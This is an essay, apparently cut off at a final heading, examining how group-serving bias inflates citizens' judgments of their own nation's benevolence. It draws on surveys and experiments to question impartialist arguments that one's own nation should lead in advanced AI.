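# Self-serving bias in national judgments of one's own benevolence, and what it does to impartial arguments for a national AI lead

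## The question, and how overrating could be recognised

People tend to judge their own country's conduct toward foreigners more kindly than foreigners judge it. Psychologists know the wider pattern as group-serving bias: the tendency to judge and explain the acts of one's own group more favourably than the same acts by another group. It becomes a practical problem when citizens of a country argue from that country's goodwill to a conclusion about who should hold power. One argument of this kind concerns artificial intelligence, and it has four steps:

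1. Everyone's welfare counts equally, whatever their nationality.
2. Whichever nation leads in advanced AI will shape everyone's future.
3. Our nation would use a lead better for the world than its rival would.
4. So our nation should lead.

A national AI lead here means that one state, or the firms under its control, has clearly more capable AI than any rival. The argument's opening step makes it impartialist, meaning that it counts every person's welfare equally. This also exposes it to trouble, because an impartialist who supports a lead needs a view about how the government treats foreigners, while someone who wants a lead for the good of compatriots does not. Impartialists usually rely on a goodwill premise, the claim that the leading nation would use its lead for the good of foreigners too.

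Critics dispute the claim that the leader in AI will shape everyone's future. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes the view that American values would spread on their own after a decisive American lead, and doubts that either side will get far enough ahead for that. *China won't win the AI race* calls the idea of an unassailable advantage from AI "tremendously underexamined". The conclusion that our nation should lead also assumes that the only choice is between two leaders, with no shared or slower path available. Even if these claims hold, the conclusion depends on a comparison between our nation and its rival, in which members of one of the two nations are judging themselves.

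A citizen of the rival country can write out the same four steps with the names exchanged. The two versions of the comparison cannot both be true, so at least one author is wrong, and neither can find out which by rechecking the steps. The choice of words doesn't help much either. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, from the American think tank Third Way, lists "global leadership as the beacon of a free world" among American values and "digital world hegemony" among Chinese ones. Those could be two names for much the same ambition or accurate descriptions of two different ones, and a reader who shares the writer's nationality is badly placed to tell.

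Some people who make the argument see that it could be self-serving. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares a future led by the Chinese Communist Party with one led by the United States. Its author, who is not American but has many American friends, asks whether preferring an American lead is "just selfish", and favours the United States on what the essay calls a fairly utilitarian view. Much of the case rests on grounds other than goodwill toward foreigners, including the West's record of moral innovation, pluralism, the larger body of AI safety work in the West, and the chance that a big American lead would leave time for caution. These grounds are still flattering judgments about a culture to which the author feels close, and not every reader shared them. One commenter, whose family had a history with the CCP, was torn and leaned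 slightly toward the CCP-led future.

### What national benevolence is

National benevolence, or goodwill toward foreigners, is the weight a state gives in practice to the welfare of people who are not its citizens. If a state acts as though it were maximising H + wF, where H is the welfare of its own citizens and F is the welfare of everyone else, then w is its national benevolence. A state with w = 1 is impartial, a state with w = 0 ignores foreigners, and a state with a negative w would accept some loss to its own citizens in order to harm foreigners. Real governments are far less consistent than this, but the formula helps to distinguish several things that people conflate in ordinary talk.

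A minister may sincerely wish foreigners well and still choose the domestic interest every time it conflicts with theirs, in which case w is close to zero.

A state's benevolence is distinct from the effects of its actions. A state that cares nothing for foreigners can do them a great deal of good by accident, for instance by paying for a vaccine that its own citizens need and that other countries later copy, while a benevolent state can do terrible harm through incompetence. An impartialist ultimately cares about effects, but benevolence matters to the argument for a national AI lead because it helps predict what a state would do with powers that nobody has yet held.

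Popularity abroad can be a poor measure of w, because people may like a country for its films or for arming their government against a neighbour.

The argument for a lead is comparative. As far as w is concerned, it requires only that our value be higher than the rival's, even if both are low. Someone can wrongly conclude that ours is higher by overrating the home country or by underrating the rival, and evidence about the first error is not necessarily evidence about the second.

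### The bias in individuals and in groups

*Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) defines the bias as a tendency to take personal responsibility for desirable outcomes and to attribute undesirable ones to external causes. In one of its examples, a driver blames the weather for a crash but credits quick reflexes for a near miss. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies of such explanations and found an average effect of 0.96 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, with some bias in nearly all samples.

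A closely related bias is the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above their typical peer. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants and found an effect size of 0.78.

The moral version is the most relevant to national goodwill, and the standard finding comes from Tappin and McKay's *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* (2016). Participants recruited online rated themselves and "the average person" on thirty traits, using a scale from 1 to 7. They gave themselves 5.93 for honesty and the average person 4.44. For trustworthiness, they gave themselves 6.10 and the average person 4.30.

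A gap like that need not be irrational. People know more about themselves than about strangers, so their cautious guesses about strangers fall nearer the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay therefore worked out how much of the gap caution could explain. They measured how closely each participant's self-ratings tracked the group's average self-rating, which shows how much a person could reasonably infer about others from their own case. They then reversed the inference and calculated which self-ratings would have been consistent with what participants believed about the average person.

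The test compared how steeply each set of ratings rose with the desirability of the trait. For moral traits, people's ratings of themselves rose by 0.76 points for each point of desirability, and their ratings of the average person by only 0.21. Self-ratings consistent with those beliefs about others would have risen by 0.25. Caution therefore explains the difference between 0.21 and 0.25, but not the rest of the gap. On this measure, 243 of the 270 people in the main analysis (90 per cent) inflated their own morality. For sociability, the same correction removed the whole average gap.

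Tappin and McKay found that almost everyone claims to be highly virtuous but discounts the same claim from other people. They identified this inconsistency without measuring anyone's actual honesty. They also point out that it may be sensible to presume only modest morality in strangers, since trusting a cheat can do more harm than doubting an honest person. Both points matter for judgments about countries.

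The method's correction applies poorly to countries. It relies on people describing themselves in much the same way, so that one's own case is a fair guide to others. States differ in power, institutions and record, so a citizen who rates the home country above average may have good grounds. The explanation of why people overrate their morality in particular does carry over. Tappin and McKay note that self-enhancement is strongest for traits that are both desirable and ambiguous, because ambiguity leaves room for a favourable reading. Goodwill toward foreigners is highly desirable and highly ambiguous.

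People extend the favour to their groups, at least in sport, where the effect is well established. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases*, Allen, Robson and colleagues (2019) gathered 69 studies of 10,515 athletes. The athletes credited wins to themselves and blamed losses on outside factors, with an effect size of 0.62 for their own results and 0.63 for their team's. The researchers found some publication bias, so the true values may be smaller, but nothing suggests that athletes favour their teams less than themselves. Shepperd and colleagues add that people in Eastern cultures show a weaker self-serving bias than Westerners but, in some research, seem more inclined to favour their groups, so people who are modest about themselves may still be biased towards their country.

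A sports team is very different from a state that harms foreigners. Schruijer, Blanz and colleagues (1994), in *The Group-Serving Bias in Evaluating and Explaining Harmful Behavior*, studied a closer case. They asked members of the Italian Communist party to judge harm done by someone from their own side or by an outsider, and they too found a bias in favour of the in-group. Szabó, Mészáros and Csertő (2017), in *The Role of Perceived In-group Moral Superiority in Reparative Intentions*, studied bias at the national level by presenting Hungarians with recent aggression by their own group. Those who believed that Hungarians had been more moral than other nations throughout history made more excuses for it. This is a correlation among Hungarians, and it doesn't show whether the belief or the habit of excusing came first.

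The error about the rival can also change independently of the error about one's own country. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, surveyed American Republicans and Democrats and found that those who felt more threatened rated the other party more harshly but did not rate their own more kindly. If that pattern holds between nations, a tense rivalry would bias the comparison used to argue for a national lead, even among people whose view of their own country had not changed.

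### Three substitutes for a direct reading

Calling a judgment biased requires a standard to compare it with. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, stress how often research on bias has been careless about this standard, and they describe a careful line of experiments from the 1960s. Participants saw coloured chips drawn from one of two bags, say one with 60 per cent red chips and one with 40 per cent, and estimated how likely it was that the chips came from each bag. The experimenters knew the contents of the bags, so they could calculate the correct degree of belief after every draw and show that people's estimates moved toward it too slowly.

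Nobody has observed a state's goodwill directly. The value of w can be inferred only from choices where the interests of foreigners and citizens conflict, and observers disagree about which choices those are. Aid to a poor country, for example, may be generosity or payment for a naval base.

Researchers who study how individuals rate themselves have faced a milder form of the problem. *Self-evaluation bias and academic performance* (2003) notes that some of them judged self-ratings against a normative model and others against social consensus. It finds fault with both approaches and recommends objective criteria. A student's opinion of his or her own ability can at least be compared with grades, but research on national benevolence has to rely on three substitutes for such criteria.

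The self-other gap is the difference between how a nation's citizens rate its conduct and how people elsewhere rate it. It measures how much the two groups disagree, but we can't tell from it which group is wrong, because foreigners have grudges and favourite allies too. People in a third country, neither the nation being judged nor its main rival, have less reason to slant their answers, though they too may know little about the matter.

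Checkable facts about conduct, such as aid budgets, refugee admissions, civilian deaths and broken treaties, can prove a specific belief false, but they cannot settle how much each item should count toward an overall verdict on a country's benevolence. For example, *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be* reports that charitable giving is 1.44 per cent of GDP in the United States and 0.03 per cent in China, the lowest of 24 major countries, but puts little weight on the figures because the two cultures and economies are so different. Private giving is also a poor guide to what a state does.

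**Experiments that keep the act fixed and change the country** can show that the name of the actor is altering the judgment, but they cannot show which of the two judgments was right. *Does it matter who harmed whom?* used a design of this kind in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that moral judgments of harm depended on whether the agent and the victim were insiders or outsiders. Such experiments rely on the principle that like cases should be treated alike, but a country's name can carry real information. Someone who knows that one state has kept its past promises and another has not may reasonably interpret the same ambiguous act differently depending on which state did it.

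Because these substitutes fail in different places, agreement among them is worth more than a strong result from any one.

### Biased and false

A biased judgment can be true. The philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm. In one of his examples, recounted in a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, someone believes that pit bulls are dangerous purely out of prejudice, with no evidence, and the belief happens to be true.

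In *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error*, Heck and Krueger make the same distinction when they measure self-enhancement. They count anyone who claims to be better than average as showing a self-enhancement bias, but count the claim as an error only if the person is not better than average. In their earlier research, about half of the participants showed the bias but only a minority were in error, because many people who really are better than average also claim to be.

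Citizens of two rival nations may both overrate their own side even if one of the two is the better choice for the world. Evidence of bias tells us how people reached their belief. It is a reason to trust their confidence less, but it does not by itself justify the opposite belief.

On the reviewer's account, a false judgment can also be free of bias. People once fitted their beliefs to the available evidence and wrongly concluded that the sun goes round the earth. The reviewer sees no bias in this, whereas Kelly's theory seems to count even misleading evidence as a source of bias. The dispute affects how to read the substitutes. Citizens whose newspapers cover every aid flight and few of the air strikes may weigh what they read fairly and still think far too highly of their government. An experiment with a fixed act would find no bias, since it gives everyone the same facts. A survey of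 foreigners would find a wide gap between their opinion and the citizens' that looked just like the result of prejudice.

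## How nations rate themselves and how others rate them

In spring 2026, 46 per cent of Americans said that the United States takes other countries' interests into account in its foreign policy. Across 36 other countries, the median share who agreed was 32 per cent. Americans were also more likely to say that the United States contributes to peace and stability around the world (57 per cent, against a median of 35 per cent abroad). Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American polling organisation, interviewed 42,151 adults abroad between 8 February and 13 May and 3,507 adults in the United States between 23 and 29 March. It counted "a great deal" and "a fair amount" as agreement.

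The self-other gap is 14 points on the first question and 22 on the second. The question about interests is closer to national benevolence because it concerns how much weight a government gives to others, while the question about peace and stability is mostly about effects. Pew's 36 countries don't include China, so the foreign respondents all live in third countries. The median across countries gives Hungary as much weight as India, so it doesn't describe the average foreigner.

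Opinion abroad also varies widely by country. In the same survey, 64 per cent of respondents in Nigeria thought the United States had regard for countries like theirs, compared with 10 per cent in France (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*). The table compares some of the other results with those for Americans, and groups people who lean towards a party with its supporters.

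| Respondents | US considers other countries' interests | US contributes to peace and stability |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 74% | 77% |
| US Republicans | 70% | 82% |
| Kenya | 68% | 74% |
| Israel | 68% | 73% |
| All Americans | 46% | 57% |
| Median of 36 countries | 32% | 35% |
| US Democrats | 24% | 35% |
| Sweden | 8% | 23% |

Pew worded its question about interests differently for Americans and for everyone else. It asked Americans about "other countries around the world" and asked people elsewhere about countries like their own. If the US government paid close attention to a few allies and ignored everyone else, an American thinking of Israel could reasonably answer "a fair amount", while a Swede could truthfully say that it disregarded Sweden's interests. The wording may therefore explain part of the 14-point gap. It doesn't explain the larger gap on peace and stability, where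 everyone answered about the world as a whole.

A gap of similar size appears on a domestic question. About 57 per cent of Americans said their government respects the personal freedoms of its own people, against a median of 39 per cent abroad. Part of the disagreement over foreign policy may therefore come from Americans viewing their country more favourably in general, rather than from a specific bias about its goodwill.

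In every country, most or all of the interviews took place after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Wike and colleagues found signs that opinion of the United States worsened in some countries as the war went on.

### The nation or the government in power

The American average combines Democrats and Republicans, who disagree with each other more than Americans as a whole disagree with the rest of the world. Democrats, at 24 per cent, were less likely than the median foreign public to think that the United States considers other countries' interests. On peace and stability, Democrats matched the foreign median, while Republicans were 47 points above it. Americans rated their country more favourably than foreigners did in 2026 mostly because Republicans did.

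Pew Research Center's *Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026) shows that 75 per cent of Americans thought their country took other countries' interests into account in 2002, when the question was first asked. The share was 59 per cent in 2007, 78 per cent in 2009 and 57 per cent in 2018. Pew collected those answers by telephone and has since moved to an online panel. It warns that the two methods can give different results, so the fall from 75 per cent in 2002 to 46 per cent in 2026 is only approximate. The online figures alone still show a steep drop, from 71 per cent in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2026.

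Democrats account for most of that drop, according to *Most Americans Now Say U.S. Foreign Policy Ignores the Interests of Other Countries* (Wike, Schulman and colleagues, 2026). Three-quarters of Democrats now say that the United States ignores other countries' interests, compared with 61 per cent during Donald Trump's first term and about half towards the end of George W. Bush's presidency. Republicans' views have barely changed. At least two-thirds of them have said that the United States considers other countries' interests in every survey since 2002, including those Pew ran under Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

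Republicans mostly rate the country generously whichever party governs, which suggests a bias toward the nation itself. Democrats seem closer to doing so only while their own party holds office, which suggests a bias toward their own party's government.

Democrats might instead be responding to what their government does. Over the same period, from 2023 to 2026, the share of foreigners who thought the United States had regard for countries like theirs fell in 19 of the 22 countries with comparable figures. In Germany it fell from 60 to 23 per cent. A Democrat who followed the news and had no partisan feeling would presumably have changed their view in the same direction.

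Survey answers about peace and stability help separate the two explanations. In 2023, under Biden, 72 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said the United States contributed to peace and stability. By 2026 the Democratic figure had dropped by 37 points and the Republican figure had risen by 12. Abroad, the share who said so fell in 19 of 22 countries, but by 30 points or more in only five. Republicans moved against foreign opinion, while Democrats moved with it but further than the public in most of those countries. Party loyalty seems to have affected both groups' answers, in addition to whatever they learned from events.

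This is awkward for anyone who relies on a goodwill premise. The premise is about how a nation would use a lead over many years, under governments that the person making the argument will sometimes support and sometimes detest. Someone who judges the nation while an administration they like is in office may be judging only that administration.

High ratings are not always praise, either. In the Pew survey, 70 per cent of Republicans said that the country considers other countries' interests, but only 45 per cent said that it should do so even if that means compromising with them. At least a quarter of Republicans therefore said that it does consider those interests but didn't say that it should on those terms. Some of them may have meant the high rating as a criticism.

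Americans accept some of the criticism their country receives abroad. In all, 83 per cent said that the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, as did 77 per cent of Republicans. Since 82 per cent of Republicans also said that the country contributes to peace and stability, at least 59 per cent of Republicans must believe both that it interferes and that it contributes to peace and stability.

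### What Chinese citizens believe the world thinks

Pew's 2026 comparison includes only one nation's rating of itself. The best evidence on China is about what its citizens believe about their country's reputation, which is slightly different from a self-rating.

Not long ago, Chinese people commonly overestimated how good life was in rich countries. In surveys between 2011 and 2014, the political scientist Haifeng Huang found that those who overestimated incomes, life expectancy and public safety there thought worse of China. When Huang gave such people the true figures in a 2012 experiment, their opinion of China rose by about nine percentage points. According to *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”* (Huang, 2021), inflated ideas of China's own power and popularity became the more conspicuous error only later. One person could make both errors, since the first concerns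 prosperity and the second concerns standing, but the change suggests that overrating one's own country is not a fixed trait of a people.

Huang then measured the newer error by asking Chinese citizens to guess the results of real opinion polls. A pilot survey in March 2020 had 2,330 respondents. For one question, respondents guessed what share of Hong Kong residents had viewed the mainland government positively in a recent poll. The median guess was 56.6 per cent, and the actual figure was 22.6 per cent.

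The main experiment followed in the spring of 2021, when 2,545 respondents guessed the percentage result of each of six polls. These included a poll of people in fourteen advanced economies on their view of China, one of people in Taiwan on reunification, and one of opinion leaders in Southeast Asia on whether they had confidence in China's contribution to global peace, prosperity and governance. On average, guesses were 34.4 percentage points too high. About 65 per cent of respondents guessed too high on all six questions, and the median guess on the Southeast Asian question was more than 50 points too high.

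Huang next picked about half of the respondents at random, reminded them of their guesses and told them the true results, such as the median of 24 per cent with a positive view of China across the fourteen advanced economies. These respondents then rated China's situation and political system about 5 points lower than the others did, and their expectations of its success abroad were 6.4 points lower. They were also less keen on aggressive diplomacy, but their other policy preferences hardly differed.

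Two to four weeks later, Huang asked the same people to guess again. Those who had seen the true results guessed 12.9 points too high on average, compared with 34.5 points for those who had not. They were also more accurate about polls that Huang had not mentioned before, such as one on Latin American opinion of China. The effects on people's ratings of China had barely faded.

In 2025 Huang repeated the exercise with 559 Chinese students at Ohio State University. They too overestimated China's reputation on every question, though by less than respondents in China on the questions both groups answered. Learning the real results made them somewhat less nationalistic. This fits Huang's view that propaganda and control of the news do much to sustain the error.

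None of these studies measures whether Chinese people overrate China's benevolence. A person could guess every poll result correctly and still think that China treats foreigners well and that the world is unfair to it. The studies also use foreign opinion as the standard of accuracy, and it may be wrong about China. They do suggest that a self-other gap can last because people who think the rest of the world already agrees with them have no reason to look for one.

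Americans appear to be better informed about their reputation. In Pew's survey, only 51 per cent thought other countries respect the United States. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 64 per cent thought the Trump administration's changes to foreign aid and global health had harmed the country's image abroad. Among Republicans, 40 per cent saw harm and 28 per cent saw a benefit. A correction like Huang's would presumably have less effect in the United States, where much of the public already knows that foreigners disapprove.

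### How far to trust the foreign raters

Foreign opinion of China has changed a good deal since Huang's main experiment. In 2020, a median of 73 per cent of people in fourteen advanced economies viewed China unfavourably. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner et al., 2026) reports that by 2026 China was more popular than the United States in most of the 36 countries Pew surveyed. The two surveys covered different countries, so their figures aren't exactly comparable. But a Chinese citizen who held the same flattering belief about foreign opinion throughout may have become more accurate simply because that opinion changed.

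Foreigners' views of the United States also divide by religion, ethnicity and party. In Israel, 96 per cent of Jews and 19 per cent of Arabs viewed the United States favourably in 2026. In Nigeria, 82 per cent of Christians and 36 per cent of Muslims did, though the figure for Muslims had been 73 per cent a year earlier. Europeans who like right-wing populist parties have more confidence in Trump than other Europeans do. If all these people were using the same evidence to estimate how much weight the United States gives to foreigners, they should not disagree so sharply.

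Some of this partiality may be accurate, however. A government can treat some foreigners much better than others, and people in each group will know most about their own treatment. An impartialist has to count every group, so the Filipino and Swedish answers are both useful, even if neither would describe American conduct in general well.

Pooling ratings from many countries reduces bias where their loyalties and grudges differ, because these partly cancel out. It doesn't help with feelings that most countries share, such as dislike of a particular president. A survey can't separate such prejudice from a shared and correct reaction to what the president did. A larger sample therefore wouldn't remove this uncertainty about the size of the American gap in 2026.

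Foreign raters are more useful for comparing two powers, since the same people judge both. Someone who distrusts all great powers will mark both down, which leaves the difference between them roughly unchanged. In the 2026 survey, a median of 34 per cent had confidence in Xi Jinping to do the right thing in world affairs, and 23 per cent in Trump. Among Canadians the figures were 35 and 20 per cent. Israelis had more confidence in Trump (66 per cent) than in Xi (no more than a third).

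Given these answers, Americans who believe their country would use power better for the world than China would can't assume that people in third countries agree. But the answers fall well short of proving that China gives foreigners more weight than the United States does, because confidence in a leader is a rough guide to national benevolence, and people may resent whichever power they deal with more.

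### What citizens think their government gives

Aid budgets provide a check on national self-ratings that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the country, and Americans have misjudged theirs for decades. In KFF's 2025 poll, the average guess was that foreign aid made up 26 per cent of the federal budget, when the share has historically been about 1 per cent. Only 11 per cent of adults put it at 1 per cent or less, and 54 per cent put it above 10 per cent.

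The Rockefeller Foundation (2026) has since asked Americans how much of the budget went to aid in the years before the large aid cuts of 2025. Some 31 per cent guessed less than 5 per cent, while 35 per cent guessed at least 20 per cent, including 8 per cent who guessed more than half. Goldberg and Woodworth (2026), in *Budgetary Illusions*, gathered surveys from more than three decades and found median guesses of roughly 20 to 25 per cent, so a few extreme answers do not fully explain the high averages.

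Americans who think of their country as a generous donor are right about the total amount it gives. According to Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid*, the United States has spent more on aid than other developed countries, but less than most of them relative to the size of its economy.

The misjudged budget is weak evidence of group-serving bias, because much of the error may be ignorance of how the budget divides up. Goldberg and Woodworth found that Americans overestimate most categories of federal spending. People with a college degree also guess lower, typically 10 to 15 per cent, compared with 23 to 25 per cent among people without one.

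People who guess high also tend to disapprove of aid. Conservatives typically guess that aid takes 20 to 25 per cent of the budget, and liberals 10 to 15 per cent. Goldberg and Woodworth estimate that about 63 per cent of those who think aid takes 60 per cent of the budget say the country spends too much on it, compared with 36 per cent of those who guess 1 per cent. Overestimating national aid may reflect resentment of the recipients as easily as national pride.

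The mistaken belief that a quarter of the American budget goes to foreigners can lend support to the premise that America has goodwill toward them, even if bias didn't cause the mistake. Spending that much would be strong evidence of goodwill.

KFF found that the share of people who thought the United States spent too much on foreign aid fell from 58 to 34 per cent once they heard the real figure. Goldberg and Woodworth found that, in the 2025 data, 62 per cent of Republicans who had first said "too much" still said so after the correction, compared with 34 per cent of such Democrats. Together, these results resemble Huang's in China, where people changed their factual beliefs more easily than their opinions about the country.

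When surveys asked Americans what share of the budget should go to foreign aid, the typical answer was about 10 per cent, ten times the real share. But most of these people believed the current share was about twice what they preferred, so they were asking for a cut. It's hard to tell from such answers how much they would give.

### What people give to foreigners

Two large experiments measured generosity with money instead of opinions. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which 18,411 people in 42 nations played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each earns more individually by holding back. Each player received a small sum and chose how much to give a partner, without knowing what the partner would do. The experimenters doubled whatever they gave.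 If both players start with 10 coins and give everything, each ends with 20. If neither gives anything, each keeps 10. If one gives everything and the other gives nothing, the giver ends with nothing and the other has 30.

Players sometimes knew their partner was a compatriot, sometimes knew the partner was a foreigner, and sometimes did not know the partner's nationality. They gave more to compatriots. The Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' summary of the study, *National parochialism is widespread around the world* (2021), reports a significant preference in 39 of the 42 nations and a visible tendency in the same direction in the other three, Poland, Peru and Hong Kong. Whether others could see the decision made no difference. The researchers attribute the pattern more to favouring one's own group than to disliking foreigners.

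This game doesn't measure goodwill alone, because a player's choice also depends on trust. Someone who wishes a foreign partner well may still hold back for fear of getting nothing in return.

In *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, Clemens, Orifici and colleagues removed that complication by giving the recipient no decisions to make, so participants had no reason to fear that a partner might hold back. In late 2023, they asked 6,182 people in 25 nations to choose how to divide money between themselves and a recipient whose nationality they knew. Each person made six such choices for recipients from each of the 25 nations.

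From the choices, the researchers calculated an angle that expresses how much a person values the recipient's payoff relative to their own. It can range from −16 to 61 degrees. An angle near zero means indifference to the recipient, one around 45 degrees means roughly equal concern for both, and a negative one means paying to leave the recipient worse off. The angle is closely related to w, the weight on foreigners' welfare, but it describes an individual and compares foreigners with oneself instead of with fellow citizens.

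People gave more to recipients from culturally similar nations and from nations they saw as like their own. Participants from wealthy nations were especially generous to people from poorer ones, and generosity was higher in nations with stable and reliable institutions. People gave less when their nation and the recipient's were in conflict, or when they perceived a conflict.

The results partly differ from those of Romano and colleagues, who found that neither cultural distance nor the quality of state institutions made a difference in the prisoner's dilemma. This may be partly because Romano and colleagues studied the gap between what people gave to compatriots and to foreigners, whereas Clemens and colleagues also looked at how much people gave to each foreign nation. People in a country with good institutions could be more generous to everyone and still favour compatriots by the usual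 margin.

Both experiments showed real goodwill toward foreigners, and the prisoner's dilemma also showed that it is weaker than goodwill toward compatriots. Neither experiment had people rate their own nation, so neither measures overrating directly. But Romano and colleagues found favouritism of similar strength across their 42 nations, and willingness to cooperate with foreigners varied far more within nations than between them. This gives little support to the belief that one's compatriots are much kinder to foreigners than other peoples are. A claim that one state would treat the world better than another has to rest mainly on differences in institutions or government policy, and small gifts between strangers reveal very little about those.

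An impartialist who favours a national AI lead has to count the rival's citizens among the foreigners who should benefit from it. If the effect of conflict that Clemens and colleagues found extends to the rivalry over AI, the leading nation's citizens would feel less generous than usual toward the rival's citizens.

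## Experiments that keep the act the same and change the country

Citizens may think highly of their own country's conduct because it really does behave better than others, and opinion surveys can't rule this out. Experiments that keep the act fixed and change only the country avoid this problem, because differences in conduct can't explain any difference in judgment.

Such a difference may still reflect favouritism or what people know of each country's record. Some experiments separate these two explanations better than others.

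### American and Soviet acts

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp (1965) found that American university students applied a double standard to similar or identical actions, depending on whether the United States or the Soviet Union had taken them.

Three years later, Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, asked 320 college freshmen for their opinions of 50 actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had recently taken, so nobody could object that one country would never do such a thing. The students almost always rated the American actions favourably and usually rated the same actions unfavourably when the Soviet Union took them.

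The gap was widest for warlike and competitive actions, fairly small for conciliatory ones, and almost absent for actions that involved the free spread of information. If the students had simply liked everything American, the gap would presumably have been similar for every kind of action. This is a problem for a goodwill premise, which is a prediction about how a state would behave while competing with a rival, because the country's name affected the students' judgments most when the actions were warlike or competitive.

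Oskamp and Hartry also used factor analysis, which finds ratings that rise and fall together. Warlike and hostile actions formed the main cluster for both countries. The three smaller clusters hardly overlapped between the countries, which suggests that the students sorted American and Soviet actions into different kinds. They may not have seen the paired actions as the same.

Some of the gap came from what the students had heard. When they received information presenting both sides, their attitudes became more neutral, and in particular they viewed American warlike actions less favorably.

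*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) repeated the exercise with American and French-Canadian university students, using the Oskamp statements that still applied and several new ones. Both groups judged American actions more favorably than similar Soviet ones, and the difference was larger among the Americans. Gender, education and party generally made little difference. The result for party is surprising because Republicans and Democrats disagreed sharply about American conduct in Pew's 2026 survey. Perhaps party matters less when the question compares the country with a foreign adversary, though the two studies are more than thirty years apart and the 1992 one used only students.

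The Canadians were not judging their own country, so self-regard in the strict sense can't explain their answers. Canada was an American ally in the Cold War, and its students may have felt loyal to the alliance, read much the same news as Americans, or correctly judged that Soviet actions were usually worse. All of these could have influenced the American students too. The difference between the Americans' gap and the Canadians' is therefore a better guide to the effect of judging one's own nation than the Americans' whole gap. Even that estimate is rough, because the Americans may also have had different information.

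The Canadian result also makes it harder to use third countries as judges, because the students came from neither of the two powers and still took a side. A sample from a country outside both alliances would have made a better comparison.

### Torture and killing

Later experimenters studied acts that most people condemn in principle. *Social identity and perceptions of torture* (Tarrant, Branscombe and colleagues, 2012) reports two studies in which British and American participants read a media report about the torture of a terrorist suspect. Some believed their own country's security services had carried it out, and others believed another country's had. Participants found the torture more morally justified when their own country's services were responsible. In the first study, this difference was linked to weaker empathy for the victim of their own services.

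Nyla Branscombe, one of the researchers, told NPR (2014) that people change the criteria they use to judge how severe a harm is when their own group's identity is at stake. If so, agreeing on a principle such as "torture is wrong" does little to prevent bias, because people can keep the principle and decide that what their own services did wasn't torture.

In *War Crimes, Punishment, and the Public*, on The Journal of Politics Blog, Niheer Dasandi and Neil Mitchell describe experiments about the murder of a civilian in custody. One group read about a soldier of unspecified nationality, while others read the same account with the nationality added. In both the United States and the United Kingdom, support for prosecution was weaker when the soldier was a compatriot. The earlier participants may have trusted their own services to have had better grounds for suspicion, but that defence is harder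 to make here.

The unspecified soldier is a useful baseline because, if the comparison had been with a Russian soldier, hostility to Russia could have produced the whole difference. But respondents might still have pictured a foreigner when the text gave no nationality, and some may have trusted their own army to discipline its soldiers without a trial.

The leniency had limits. Respondents were significantly more willing to prosecute a compatriot for sexual abuse that involved no loss of life, and in a second American survey they were more willing to prosecute a US soldier for financial extortion than for murder. Dasandi and Mitchell infer that people shield soldiers who seem to be acting for the nation, but not those who seem to be acting for themselves. Governments usually act in the nation's name when they deal with foreigners, so on this account their citizens would judge those acts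 more leniently.

*Norms, national identity, and public support for prosecuting soldiers* (2026) tests four kinds of message meant to reduce this bias in the same two countries. Only messages about principled conduct by close, like-minded allies raised willingness to prosecute in both countries, and the result depended heavily on which ally the message named. Messages about the government's own commitment to humanitarian norms had little effect.

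### Just and unjust causes

For *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave each of 750 American adults one of five invented news stories about a war between two fictional countries, Eastland and Westria. In one version, Eastland invaded without provocation and killed 500 soldiers in an assault on a Westrian base. In another, Eastland had been invaded and made an identical assault as part of its counterattack.

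According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* (2019), 62.8 per cent said the Eastland soldiers had acted ethically when they were defending their country, and 22 per cent said so when they were the aggressors. Two other versions added a massacre of unarmed civilians, mostly soldiers' wives and children. Even then, 43 per cent wanted no punishment for the killers if Eastland's cause was just, compared with 18.5 per cent if it was unjust.

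Because Americans had no tie to either imaginary country, the result isn't evidence of national bias. Sagan told Stanford News that he had thought Americans were too forgiving only of their own military, but the survey suggested they would excuse anyone they believed to be on the just side. This tendency can still produce a national double standard, because people who sincerely apply one rule to every army will excuse their own most often if they usually believe their own wars are just.

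Philosophers dispute whether the rule itself is mistaken. Traditional just war theorists judge soldiers only by how they fight. Revisionists hold that soldiers who serve an unjust cause share some responsibility for it. That would make the difference in judgments of the assault on the base at least partly reasonable. Sagan and Valentino point out that the public's tolerance of the massacre goes well beyond anything revisionists defend.

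Other results suggest that people don't excuse everything soldiers do for a just cause. Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality* describes separate studies in which people usually judged soldiers on the just side more kindly, but found acts such as defiling enemy corpses equally indefensible on both sides. Participants answered on seven-point scales, which may have hidden small differences at the extremes. People may also condemn two atrocities equally but want to punish only one, which would make these findings consistent with the massacre result. *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), a reply to Sagan and Valentino, warns against leaping to broad conclusions.

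### Russian and Ukrainian strikes

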